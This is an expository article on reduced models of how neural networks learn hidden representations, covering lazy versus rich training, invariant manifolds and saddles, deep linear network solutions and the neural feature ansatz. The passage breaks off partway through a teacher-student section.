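# Reduced models of how neural networks learn their internal representations

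## Hidden representations, training dynamics and reduced models

A reduced model of training replaces the many equations that govern a neural network's weights with a small set. Researchers build such models to explain which features of the input the network's inner layers come to respond to, in what order, and how fast. They usually assume that the weights, or the activations they produce, change in a simple pattern, such as along a single direction, and then solve for the few numbers that the pattern leaves undetermined. Much of this method comes from statistical physics, which describes a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than the position of each molecule.

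### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. In the plainest kind, the fully connected network, the input is a list of numbers x. Each layer multiplies the previous list by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry:

h₀ = x,  hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ),

and a last matrix turns the final list into the output f(x). A popular choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of hₗ is the activation of one neuron, and the whole vector hₗ is the hidden representation of x at layer l. A feature is a property of the input, say an edge in an image, that a direction or a group of neurons in this representation responds to.

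The loss L measures the network's error on training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). A common form is half the sum of squared errors, ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random weights θ and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, θ → θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. As the step size goes to zero, training becomes a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L, called gradient flow. Most reductions start from gradient flow because it is easier to solve, but it misses some effects of finite steps. For a model that multiplies two weights, f = ab, gradient flow keeps a² − b² fixed, while each finite step shrinks it by a factor 1 − (ηg)², where g is the slope of the loss in the product ab. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) traces how such finite-step effects break the conservation laws of gradient flow and bring the two factors into balance.

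Researchers know these equations exactly. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters can also record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not a lack of access. The equations are nonlinear, couple up to hundreds of billions of weights, and depend on data that has no known simple description. Solving them numerically just means training the network, which doesn't explain why it turned out as it did. This makes it appealing to study what the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, in *Models of representation learning dynamics*, calls a surrogate model, which is simple enough to analyse but keeps the key features of the full problem.

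### Kernels, and lazy and rich training

Two networks can represent inputs equally well even if their neurons are in a different order, so it often helps to look at similarities between inputs instead of single activations. The kernel of a layer with n neurons is K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′)/n, where h(x) is the vector of the layer's activations on input x. The kernel is large when the layer represents x and x′ alike, and tracking it during training is one way to study how a representation forms.

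A second kernel governs the output. Applying the chain rule to gradient flow on the squared loss gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a change of weights that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In general Θ changes as the weights do. But in a sufficiently wide network, as *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts from earlier work, the weights stay near their starting values throughout, Θ stays nearly constant, and one can solve the equation outright. The training error then splits into independent components, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate.

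In lazy training, the network's output changes a great deal while its hidden representations hardly change. In rich training, or feature learning, the representations adapt to the task. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both in one network. They train a network of 200 ReLU neurons, whose output is multiplied by a constant α, to imitate a three-neuron "teacher" network on two-dimensional inputs. With α = 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weight vectors barely move. The larger α is, the less the weights have to change to fit the data.

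*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes whether an infinite-width network is in the lazy or rich regime to the relation between initial scale, learning rate and width. These regimes are better thought of as the ends of a range. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a network's position in this range depends on the overall size of its initial weights and their relative size across layers, and that an intermediate position generalises best for some tasks. According to Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), whether a sharp transition separates the two ends depends on the model.

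*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the word "lazy", objecting that earlier authors looked only at single neurons and that the hidden layer as a whole does evolve, even at infinite width. These observations could both hold. If each of n neurons shifts by about 1/√n, the individual shifts vanish as n grows, but the vector of shifts still has length about 1. The length of the representation itself grows like √n, though, so the relative change also vanishes. Relative change is what matters for how features form, so the lazy regime remains poorly suited to studying that question.

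### What a reduction should explain

In the rich regime, the loss often falls in stages, with plateaus where it hardly changes followed by quick drops. Ideally, a reduced model would explain what causes the plateaus, which features appear first and when, and how all this depends on the data, the width and the initial weights.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that any point where a narrow network would stop training has counterparts in every wider network of the same architecture, where they are typically saddles. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, so training becomes very slow nearby and the loss plateaus. On the plateaus they study, the network computes roughly what a smaller network could, and it leaves a plateau by starting to use one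 or a few more units.

Which weights become large next depends on how weights grow while they are small, as two toy equations show. In the first, a strength v obeys dv/dt = sv, where s is the strength of a correlation in the data. Then v grows exponentially, and the data determine the order. If two directions have s = 1 and s = ½, the
weaker has grown only about 32-fold by the time the stronger has grown a thousandfold. In the second, dv/dt = v², which has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, while the second is still below 0.01. A chance difference of ten per cent in the initial weights has then grown to a factor of about a hundred.

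Linear networks (those without σ) start out in the exponential way, and linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layer in language models, starts out in the quadratic way. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the two to respond differently to the same change, and their simulations agreed. Adding units did not affect the plateaus of linear networks but shortened those of linear attention, because the leading values are closer together when there are more random starting values. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than a good fit to one loss curve, because a wrong mechanism would have been unlikely to predict both results.

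### Ansatz, order parameter and closure

An ansatz is an assumed form for the solution that leaves only a few unknown numbers or functions to find. For example, one ansatz is that all weight vectors stay parallel to one fixed direction r, which leaves only each neuron's length along r unknown.

An order parameter is a number that summarises the state of a large system. The standard example in physics is magnetisation, which *The Many Faces of Mean Field Theory* (Praturu, 2026) explains at length. In a simple model of a magnet, each spin in a grid points up or down. The magnetisation is the average of the spins, which is zero while they are disordered and becomes non-zero when they line up. In a neural network, the usual counterpart is an overlap between a weight vector and the target direction, which is the direction in input space that the correct answer depends on.

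Order parameters are only useful if their future values can be predicted from their present ones. A set of variables is closed when their rates of change depend only on those variables. The toy equations above illustrate this. If many units each obey dv/dt = sv with the same s, their average m obeys dm/dt = sm, so m is closed. If they instead obey dv/dt = v², m grows at a rate equal to the average of v², which m does not determine. For example, m is 0.5 both when all units equal 0.5 and when half equal 0 and half equal 1, but the average of v² is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The equation for the average of v² then involves the average of v³, and so on without end. A theorist has to find better variables or impose a closure, for example by replacing the average of v² with m², which ignores the differences between units.

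Sometimes a few variables are enough to describe a network's performance. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study an attention layer that must find the one relevant item in a sequence. The layer has two weight vectors, of any dimension, and the data contain two hidden directions. The expected error depends on seven numbers: the four overlaps between weight vectors and hidden directions, the lengths of the two weight vectors, and their overlap with each other.

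### Testing an ansatz

A check of an ansatz has four steps.

1. Substitute the assumed form into the gradient of the loss.
2. Check that the gradient keeps the form, that is, has no component pointing out of it.
3. Push the weights slightly off the form and work out whether the departure shrinks or grows.
4. Train the full network with no restriction and compare.

An ansatz that passes step 2 describes an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it starts inside. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) gives a minimal example, a network with two neurons, a₁exp(w₁x) + a₂exp(w₂x). If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, the two neurons have equal gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron, for any data and any loss. The same is true of identical neurons in any fully connected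 layer, and of ReLU neurons with proportional weights. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that identical neurons also stay identical at any learning rate and batch size under stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a random batch of examples.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for generic two-layer networks with an analytic, non-polynomial activation function, every manifold that is invariant for all data and all losses comes from symmetries of the architecture. An ansatz of any other form is therefore either an approximation or dependent on special data.

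A snapshot of the tanh network early in training would support the ansatz of parallel weights, but the ansatz fails at step 2. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that is nearly a straight line around zero, so small initial weights grow as they would in a linear network and line up along one direction. But parallel weights are not generally an invariant manifold for tanh, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the weights need not stay parallel once they are large enough for the curvature of tanh to matter.

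Step 3 is to determine whether the manifold is stable. Close to the manifold, a small departure δ typically obeys dδ/dt = λδ, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Stability may differ between directions of departure. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a study of networks that lose the ability to learn new tasks, distinguishes manifolds to which perturbed weights return, manifolds from which they escape, and manifolds where escape depends on the direction of the perturbation.

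Step 4 requires looking at the weights or the representations, because the loss curve alone cannot reliably distinguish lazy training from feature learning. Zhang and colleagues produced a smooth exponential fall in the loss, which many researchers treat as a sign of lazy training, in a linear network that was learning features. They started the network near an invariant manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task required.

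### An exact reduction that ends in the wrong place

A made-up loss with two variables shows why step 3 matters even when step 2 succeeds perfectly. Take

L(u, v) = (u − 1)²/2 − uv²/2 + v⁴/4 + 1/2,

for which gradient flow is

du/dt = 1 − u + v²/2,  dv/dt = v(u − v²).

The ansatz is v = 0. Substituting it gives dv/dt = 0, so the line is invariant, leaving the closed equation du/dt = 1 − u. The solution with u = 0 at t = 0 is u = 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The reduction is exact. It predicts that the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 and that training ends at u = 1.

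When the full system starts at u = 0, v = 0.001, its distance from the line, v, grows as soon as u is positive, because dv/dt is approximately uv near the line. Once u has settled near 1, v is about 0.001·eᵗ⁻¹. At t = 6, v is still only 0.15 and the loss is 0.49. Judging by the loss, training would seem to have finished. The system leaves the line permanently at about t = 8 and ends at u = 2, v = 1.41, where the loss is 0.

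The reduction correctly predicted the first six units of time and the height of the plateau, but not where training ends. It also can't predict the plateau's length, which comes from the stability calculation. In that calculation, v reaches order 1 at about t = 1 + ln(1/v₀), where v₀ is its starting value, so making v₀ a thousand times smaller prolongs the run along the line by 6.9 units of time. When a reduction fails step 3, the growth rate of the departure therefore still gives the timing of the next stage.

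*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) discusses a closely related function, x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2. Starting points with y = 0 lead to the saddle at the origin, and practically all others lead to a minimum at y = 1 or y = −1. The paper's general theorem covers smooth functions and saddles from which the loss curves downward in at least one direction. With a random start and a small enough constant step, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to such a saddle. A reduced model that settles at one therefore cannot describe the eventual outcome of ordinary gradient descent. It may still describe what an experimenter sees, because the theorem doesn't limit how long gradient descent can stay near a saddle, and a real run may stop before it leaves.

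Noise can stabilise a reduction that is unstable under gradient flow. Chen and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent near an invariant set on which the random part of the gradient across the set vanishes. For one direction of departure, they found that the set attracts training if L″ + D″/2 is positive, where L″ is the curvature of the loss across the set and D″ is the curvature of the noise strength, which scales with the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the example, L″ is −1 once u has settled at 1, so noise with D″ above 2 would keep training on the line and make the reduction valid. They also found neurons in trained deep networks that had collapsed to zero or become copies of one another, so the effect is not confined to toy losses. Stability therefore depends on both the ansatz and the optimiser, and a result for gradient flow may not hold for stochastic gradient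 descent.

### Three meanings of "mean field"

Several of the best-known reductions are called mean-field theories. Praturu describes their common idea as replacing an interacting problem with a non-interacting one plus a consistency condition. In a magnet, each spin responds to the average m of its neighbours instead of to the neighbours themselves, and the resulting average must equal m. With no external field, this gives m = tanh(βzJm), where z is the number of neighbours, J is the interaction strength and β is the inverse temperature. The only solution is m = 0 until βzJ exceeds 1, when non-zero solutions appear and the spins line up. In neural network theory, the term refers to three different things.

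One reduced model describes very wide networks during training. If the output is an average over N neurons, (1/N)Σaᵢσ(wᵢ·x), then as N grows each neuron's contribution becomes negligible, and it is enough to track how the distribution of neurons changes. The factor 1/N is essential, because replacing it with 1/√N, under otherwise standard scaling, gives the lazy limit instead. The equations of motion for the distribution need separate treatment.

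Another reduced model describes the end of training. Long noisy training with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) draws weights from a probability distribution, the posterior, which balances fit to the data against the size of the weights and makes every neuron depend on every other. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) approximates the posterior by treating the neurons as independent draws from one shared distribution. Each neuron responds to the network's average output, and the shared distribution has to reproduce that average. The theory allows finite width, and Göring and colleagues distinguish it from the 1/N scaling that is also called mean field. Because the posterior is a stationary state, a theory of it can predict how much data or how little noise a feature needs to appear, but not how long a plateau in training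 lasts.

The remaining use is in untrained networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) follows a signal through layers of random weights by replacing each neuron's summed input with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance. This calculation helps researchers choose initial weights that let deep networks train, but it doesn't model learning, so it can't explain learned features.

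## Deep linear networks: fixed directions with growing strengths

A linear network has no activation function, so its output is a matrix times its input, however many layers it has. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, but they change how it learns, because the output then depends on products of weights, which makes gradient flow nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the gradient flow equations for a special family of starting weights. In their solution, each feature has a fixed direction and a growing strength, a pattern many later reductions share.

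### One equation per mode

A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. The gradient of the squared loss depends on the data only through the correlations among the inputs and the matrix C = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which holds the correlations between outputs and inputs. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, so that the first matrix is the identity. Gradient flow is then

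τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where the time constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The next step is to split C into its singular modes,

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, the uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in output space, and the strengths sₖ run from largest to smallest. Each mode links a pattern in the input to the pattern it predicts in the output. In a lecture example, Saxe takes four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and properties such as "can move" and "has petals". The strongest mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

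The ansatz gives each mode its own direction rₖ in the hidden layer, perpendicular to all the others:

W₁ = Σₖ qₖrₖvₖᵀ,  W₂ = Σₖ pₖuₖrₖᵀ.

The first layer detects vₖ and signals it along rₖ, and the second layer turns that signal into uₖ. Substituting these forms into the gradient gives matrices of the same form, so the aligned weights are an invariant manifold. Only the strengths change, and each mode evolves on its own:

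τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

This is the model that multiplies two weights, for which gradient flow keeps p² − q² fixed. If both weights start small, p and q are nearly equal once they have grown, and the product a = pq obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

which starts at a₀, grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at s. It reaches s/2 at

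t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 is half learned after about 1.33τ, and a mode with s = 1 after about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4 per cent of its final value. The network therefore learns the strongest structure in the data first. In Saxe's example, it learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish.

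Smaller initial strengths separate the stages further. With a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the strong mode is 90 per cent learned at 2.9τ, while the weak one doesn't reach 10 per cent until 5.8τ. The loss hardly changes between these times. The plateau is explained entirely by the time the next mode takes to grow from almost nothing.

The solution also describes the hidden representation. When p = q, the similarity of two inputs in the hidden layer is

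h(x)·h(x′) = Σₖ aₖ(t)(vₖ·x)(vₖ·x′),

so inputs that differ only along vₖ have nearly the same representation until aₖ grows. The directions rₖ drop out of this formula. They depend on the initial weights and determine which neurons carry a mode, so the theory predicts the geometry of the representation but not the role of any single neuron. Equations of the same form also appear in a theory that follows the representations of just two inputs as they move together or apart.

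Saxe and colleagues tested the S-curve formula on networks that did not start on the manifold. The data were 32 items from a five-level binary tree, each with 1,000 features. The formula approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started with small random weights, and of a tanh network on the same task. The simulated networks learned somewhat later than the formula predicted, because misaligned modes compete with each other and because tanh saturates. Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement with the tanh network to depend on the problem and to end once the activations leave the nearly linear part of tanh.

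With L weight matrices and equal strengths in every layer, the equation becomes τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L)(s − a). For L = 2, early growth is exponential, so the time a mode takes to grow depends only logarithmically on a₀. For L = 3, the growth rate relative to a is proportional to a^(1/3) while a is small, so growth starts very slowly and then speeds up. A three-layer mode with s = 1 takes about 9.1τ to reach half strength from a₀ = 0.001 and about 99τ from a₀ = 10⁻⁶, whereas a two-layer mode takes 6.9τ from a₀ = 10⁻⁶.

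Depth also makes random starting weights a poorer match to the ansatz. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. When the weights started on the manifold and the learning rate was tuned for each depth, training time levelled off as depth increased, as the theory predicted. With Gaussian starting weights, it kept growing, because the product of many Gaussian matrices greatly stretches a few directions and shrinks almost all the others, so most modes start with a tiny strength. Training time did not keep growing when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which neither stretch nor shrink any direction.

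### Why small weights line up

Random weights do not start in the assumed form, so it needs explaining why the aligned solution describes them at all. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, work this out for a network with one output, f(x) = wᵀWx, and a target sβ·x, where β is a unit vector. While the output is still close to zero, gradient flow with τ = 1 is approximately

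dw/dt = sWβ,  dW/dt = swβᵀ.

Training changes only Wβ, the part of W that responds to the target direction β. Wβ and w drive each other's growth, and both grow as e^(st), while the rest of W keeps its initial size. After a time of order 1/s, regardless of the scale σ of the initial weights, the growing part dominates and every hidden neuron responds mainly to β. The loss falls only when the product of the two layers becomes comparable to s, which takes a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²) and so takes longer when the initial weights are smaller.

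Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the representation takes its final shape while the loss curve is still flat. Afterwards, the neural tangent kernel is proportional to x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′), and only its overall size grows. Kernel regression predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples, and with the network's final kernel it computes nearly the same function as the trained network. Lazy training would use the initial kernel instead.

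Atanasov and colleagues also saw alignment come before kernel growth in nonlinear networks. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones, the kernel's alignment with the labels settled at about t = 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel began to move at about t = 300. A convolutional Wide-ResNet, trained on 100 whitened photographs with the Adam optimiser, also finished aligning before its kernel grew. As σ shrinks in linear networks with three or more layers, alignment and the drop in loss slow down in the same proportion, so theory no longer guarantees a widening gap between them, though alignment still came first in simulations.

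Whitening matters more, because if the inputs have covariance Σ, the first layer initially aligns with Σβ and turns towards β only later. Suppose the variance is 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and β lies at 45 degrees between them. The weights first line up at 14 degrees from the high-variance axis, then turn by 31 degrees as the loss falls. A reduced model with a fixed direction and a growing strength leaves out this turn. In ReLU networks trained on photographs, Atanasov and colleagues found that the less they whitened the data, the longer the alignment kept changing and the worse the final kernel reproduced the network, though it still did much better than the initial kernel. Since natural images are far from white, the clean separation into two phases is partly a result of preprocessing.

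### Larger and unequal starting weights

The S-curve assumes that the two layers start with equal strengths. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, drop that assumption and allow any starting weights with

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where λ measures how much larger the second layer is than the first. Gradient flow conserves λ. For a single aligned mode λ is p² − q², and since (p² + q²)² = λ² + 4a², the equation for the product becomes

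τ da/dt = (s − a)√(λ² + 4a²).

At λ = 0 this is the equation for the S-curve. When |λ| is large, the square root hardly changes during training, so a approaches s exponentially at the rate |λ|/τ, regardless of s. With λ = 10 and a₀ near zero, the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both reach half strength at about 0.07τ. The network no longer learns the modes in stages from strong to weak.

Dominé and colleagues also solve the case where the weights are not aligned with the modes. They stack the two layers into one matrix Q, with W₁ᵀ above W₂, and follow QQᵀ. Its blocks are W₂W₁, which is the network's function, and W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ, which give the similarities that each layer represents. With whitened inputs these blocks form a closed set:

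τ d(QQᵀ)/dt = F QQᵀ + QQᵀF − (QQᵀ)²,

where F contains only C and λ. This is a matrix Riccati equation, which has an explicit solution. The price of avoiding the alignment ansatz is a larger set of variables, plus the conditions on λ and on the width, which must equal the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

The solution shows how the representation depends on λ. At λ = 0, both layers come to reflect the structure of the task, even if the weights start large. At large |λ|, the network computes the same function, but only the layer with the smaller weights becomes structured, while the other treats all directions alike. A network that narrows from input to output mixes the two regimes when its first layer has much larger weights than its second. The first layer then covers only part of the input space. Training looks lazy at first, but the network cannot fit the target until the first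 layer turns, which starts a delayed rich phase. A network that starts out lazy can therefore still learn features later.

### From saddle to saddle

In the aligned solution, a network that has learned one mode but not the next sits close to a saddle. Its weights have rank one, so all neurons respond to the same input direction, and a network with a single hidden neuron could compute the same function. This is the simplest case of the plateaus that Zhang and colleagues trace to narrower networks. In their account, weights leaving a saddle with h effective units stay close to an invariant manifold of effective width h + 1, which leads to the next saddle, or to a solution if h + 1 units are enough to fit the data.

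For linear networks, they calculate how closely the escape follows the manifold. If all weights start at a size ε, then by the time the weights of the strongest mode reach order 1, all other weights are at most of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). In the example with strengths 3 and 1, a₀ = 0.001 corresponds to ε of about 0.03, which leaves the weaker weights at about 0.1. The product of two such weights is about 0.01, or 1 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent from the exact solution. The process then repeats with what remains of C after the learned mode is removed. If several modes have equal strength, the network learns them together and the effective width jumps by the number of those modes.

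A "unit" is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional versions of linear and ReLU networks, along with quadratic networks and linear self-attention, on tasks that need two units. All six passed a saddle where one unit would have been enough to compute the network's output. In the ReLU networks, the weight vectors at this saddle pointed in the same direction. In linear attention and quadratic networks, one unit was large and the rest stayed near zero, as in the toy equation dv/dt = v².

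The saddles and manifolds exist in all these architectures, at any depth, but the calculation of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. For ReLU and deep networks, the evidence for this movement comes from simulations. Tanh networks do not meet the requirement that the escape from a saddle follow an invariant manifold. Training must also start near a manifold with too few effective units. Large random initial weights do not meet this requirement and generally produce no staged learning. Linear networks with a single output need only one effective unit, so they have no second stage.

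The linear theory also extends to some nonlinear tasks. A ReLU neuron is linear whenever it is active, so Saxe describes a nonlinear network as a set of linear pathways with gates that switch them on for particular inputs. In the exclusive-or task, where the output depends on whether two binary inputs differ, he uses four pathways, each open for one of the four examples. The resulting formula closely matched the loss of ordinary ReLU networks trained from small initial weights. However, the theorist has to specify the gates, whereas a real network has to learn when each neuron is active.

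### How noise can select the direction

In the networks described so far, the data determine which direction dominates. In a recurrent network, which feeds its neurons' activity back into itself over time, other influences can also determine this. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies a linear network of N neurons that receives a random signal and has to output a running sum in which older inputs fade at a rate c*. Its weights are a read-in vector, a readout vector and an N × N matrix of recurrent connections, N(N + 2) numbers in all. The neurons are noisy, and some directions of their joint activity are noisier than others.

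When the weights are small, each direction evolves separately. Without weight decay, read-in and readout weights along a direction with noise variance ν grow at the rate

−ν/4γ + √(ν²/16γ² + 1/(c* + γ)²),

where γ is the rate at which a neuron's activity leaks away. Noisier directions grow more slowly, because noise penalises the readout weights along them. With γ = c* = 1, the rate is 0.41 for ν = 0.4 and 0.12 for ν = 4. Over 20 units of time, the quieter direction gains a factor of about 340 on the noisier one. All the weights then line up with the least noisy direction. Without noise, many directions solve the task equally well and the initial weights decide between them.

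The alignment ansatz leaves three scalars: the read-in strength u, the readout strength v, and the rate c at which the network forgets. The response to a brief input is uv e^(−ct), so the task requires uv = 1 and c = c*. Noise of strength σ² in the chosen direction breaks the conservation law that keeps the layers balanced:

d(u² − v²)/dt = σ²v²/c.

The right-hand side is positive, so the read-in weights grow and the readout weights shrink, which preserves the signal while reducing the noise in the output. Without weight decay, this continues forever. Weight decay limits the read-in weights, and above a critical noise level the network does best by outputting nothing. By Vastola and Rajan's formula, that level is about σ² = 2.15 when c* = 1 and the weight decay is 0.2. Their theory shows that noise can determine a learned direction, but it assumes a linear network, a single input and weights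 that start near zero, so it does not establish how often this happens in nonlinear networks.

### The neural feature ansatz

Balance between layers has another consequence, one that researchers can check in a trained network without knowing its history. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where n is the number of examples and the gradients are with respect to the input. Its largest eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, after training, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to a power of A. The first layer would then amplify each input direction according to how much the output depends on it.

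In a two-layer linear network with balanced layers, this follows in one line. The gradient of the function is the same for every input, so

A = (W₂W₁)ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

So W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of A. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the eigenvalues of A are 9 and 1 at the end of training, and those of W₁ᵀW₁ are 3 and 1. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that with L balanced layers, W₁ᵀW₁ is A raised to the power 1/L. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay of strength κ multiplies the imbalance by e^(−2κt), so the relation holds in the long run.

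In a network with five linear layers trained from an unbalanced start, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and A^(1/5) reached 1.000, but it was already 0.915 before training. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz unless it is compared with the value for untrained weights.

Tansley and colleagues also give a ReLU network for which the ansatz is false. The target is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. Two neurons with W₁ equal to the identity fit it perfectly, so W₁ᵀW₁ is also the identity. But the two neurons are active together on a quarter of the inputs, so A has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of ¼, and no positive power of that matrix is proportional to the identity. In a wider network, extra neurons with zero output weight can make the ansatz true again without changing the function, so the function alone does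 not determine whether the ansatz holds. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that exact fits to a one-direction target share the same averaged gradient product even when their hidden representations differ.

Earlier experiments nevertheless found the relation in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, explain why it often holds, starting from a condition that they can prove. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by W, and training with weight decay κ has converged. The gradient with respect to W is then zero:

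κW + (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢhᵢᵀ = 0,

where dᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on example i. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns Wᵀdᵢ into gᵢ, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and gives

WᵀW = −(1/κn) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

In a related kernel model, they show that multiplying this expression by WᵀW gives a sum over the same pairs of examples as the AGOP, but with different coefficients. The product resembles the AGOP when the coefficients are similar. They also construct training problems in which the exact condition holds but the ansatz is almost uncorrelated with the true WᵀW.

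In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the exact condition generally matched WᵀW better than the ansatz did. But the condition holds wherever training stops, whatever features the network has learned, so a good match mainly shows that training has converged. The ansatz is a stronger claim because it can be false even then.

Another test turns each relation into a learning rule. Boix-Adsera and colleagues start from a kernel method, use the relation to compute a matrix, transform the inputs with that matrix and repeat. The rule based on the ansatz averaged 85.10 per cent accuracy across 120 tabular datasets and the rule based on the exact condition averaged 85.22 per cent, compared with 83.71 per cent for a kernel that learns no features. Both rules also reproduced grokking on modular addition, but they learned different feature matrices from the same training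 data. We therefore can't tell from good performance and a familiar learning curve which relation a neural network follows.

### Alignment from noise and weight decay

The linear derivation relies on the balance between layers. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a different cause that does not require linearity. Under their canonical representation hypothesis, three matrices on each side of a layer's weights W become proportional to one another: the average of hhᵀ for the activations h, the average of ggᵀ for the gradients g of the loss with respect to those activations, and WᵀW on the input side or WWᵀ on the output side. This gives six pairwise relations, one of which resembles the neural feature ansatz, with gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the output.

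The proposed mechanism is a balance between two effects late in training. Random batches make the weights fluctuate, which expands the representation along directions with large gradients, while weight decay contracts it. If the activations, gradients and weights have all stopped changing on average, the two effects must cancel in every direction, so the matrices must be proportional. The proof also assumes that the sizes of the activations and gradients vary little between examples. When all six relations hold, the layer keeps only the directions that affect the loss and gives them equal weight.

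This state is hard to reach. With ordinary batch sizes, the updates never shrink to zero, so the weights keep fluctuating even when the loss is close to zero. This problem is worst in early layers, where the updates spread over many directions. With small weight decay, some of the matrices that should become proportional differ enormously in size, and gradient descent may need longer than any practical run to make them proportional.

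The experiments fit that account. In a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, all six relations held well in the last two fully connected layers after training on CIFAR-10, and across experiments later layers were generally better aligned than early ones. When only some of the relations hold, Ziyin and colleagues predict power laws between the matrices. Almost all the positive exponents they measured lay between ⅓ and 3, the range their theorem allows. However, the theory permits up to 64 combinations of relations that hold or fail, and different layers of one network can have different combinations. A measured power law is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than all six relations holding at once. The theory also gives only rough guidance on which combination to expect in a given layer.

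## Overlap with a target direction

In a deep linear network, the correlations between inputs and outputs determine every direction that the network learns. A nonlinear target can be uncorrelated with every input and still depend on a direction that the network has to find to predict it. One example is the target (β·x)², where β is a unit vector and the inputs x are Gaussian. Researchers study how a network finds β by tracking the overlap between β and the network's weights.

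### Why overlaps can be enough

In the teacher-student setting, a fixed network (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) trains on those labels. The theorist knows the teacher's weights, and therefore which features the student should find. Suppose the teacher has M hidden neurons with weight vectors βₙ, the student has K hidden neurons with weight vectors wᵢ, and each network's output is the sum of its hidden neurons' activations. Each input has d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1.

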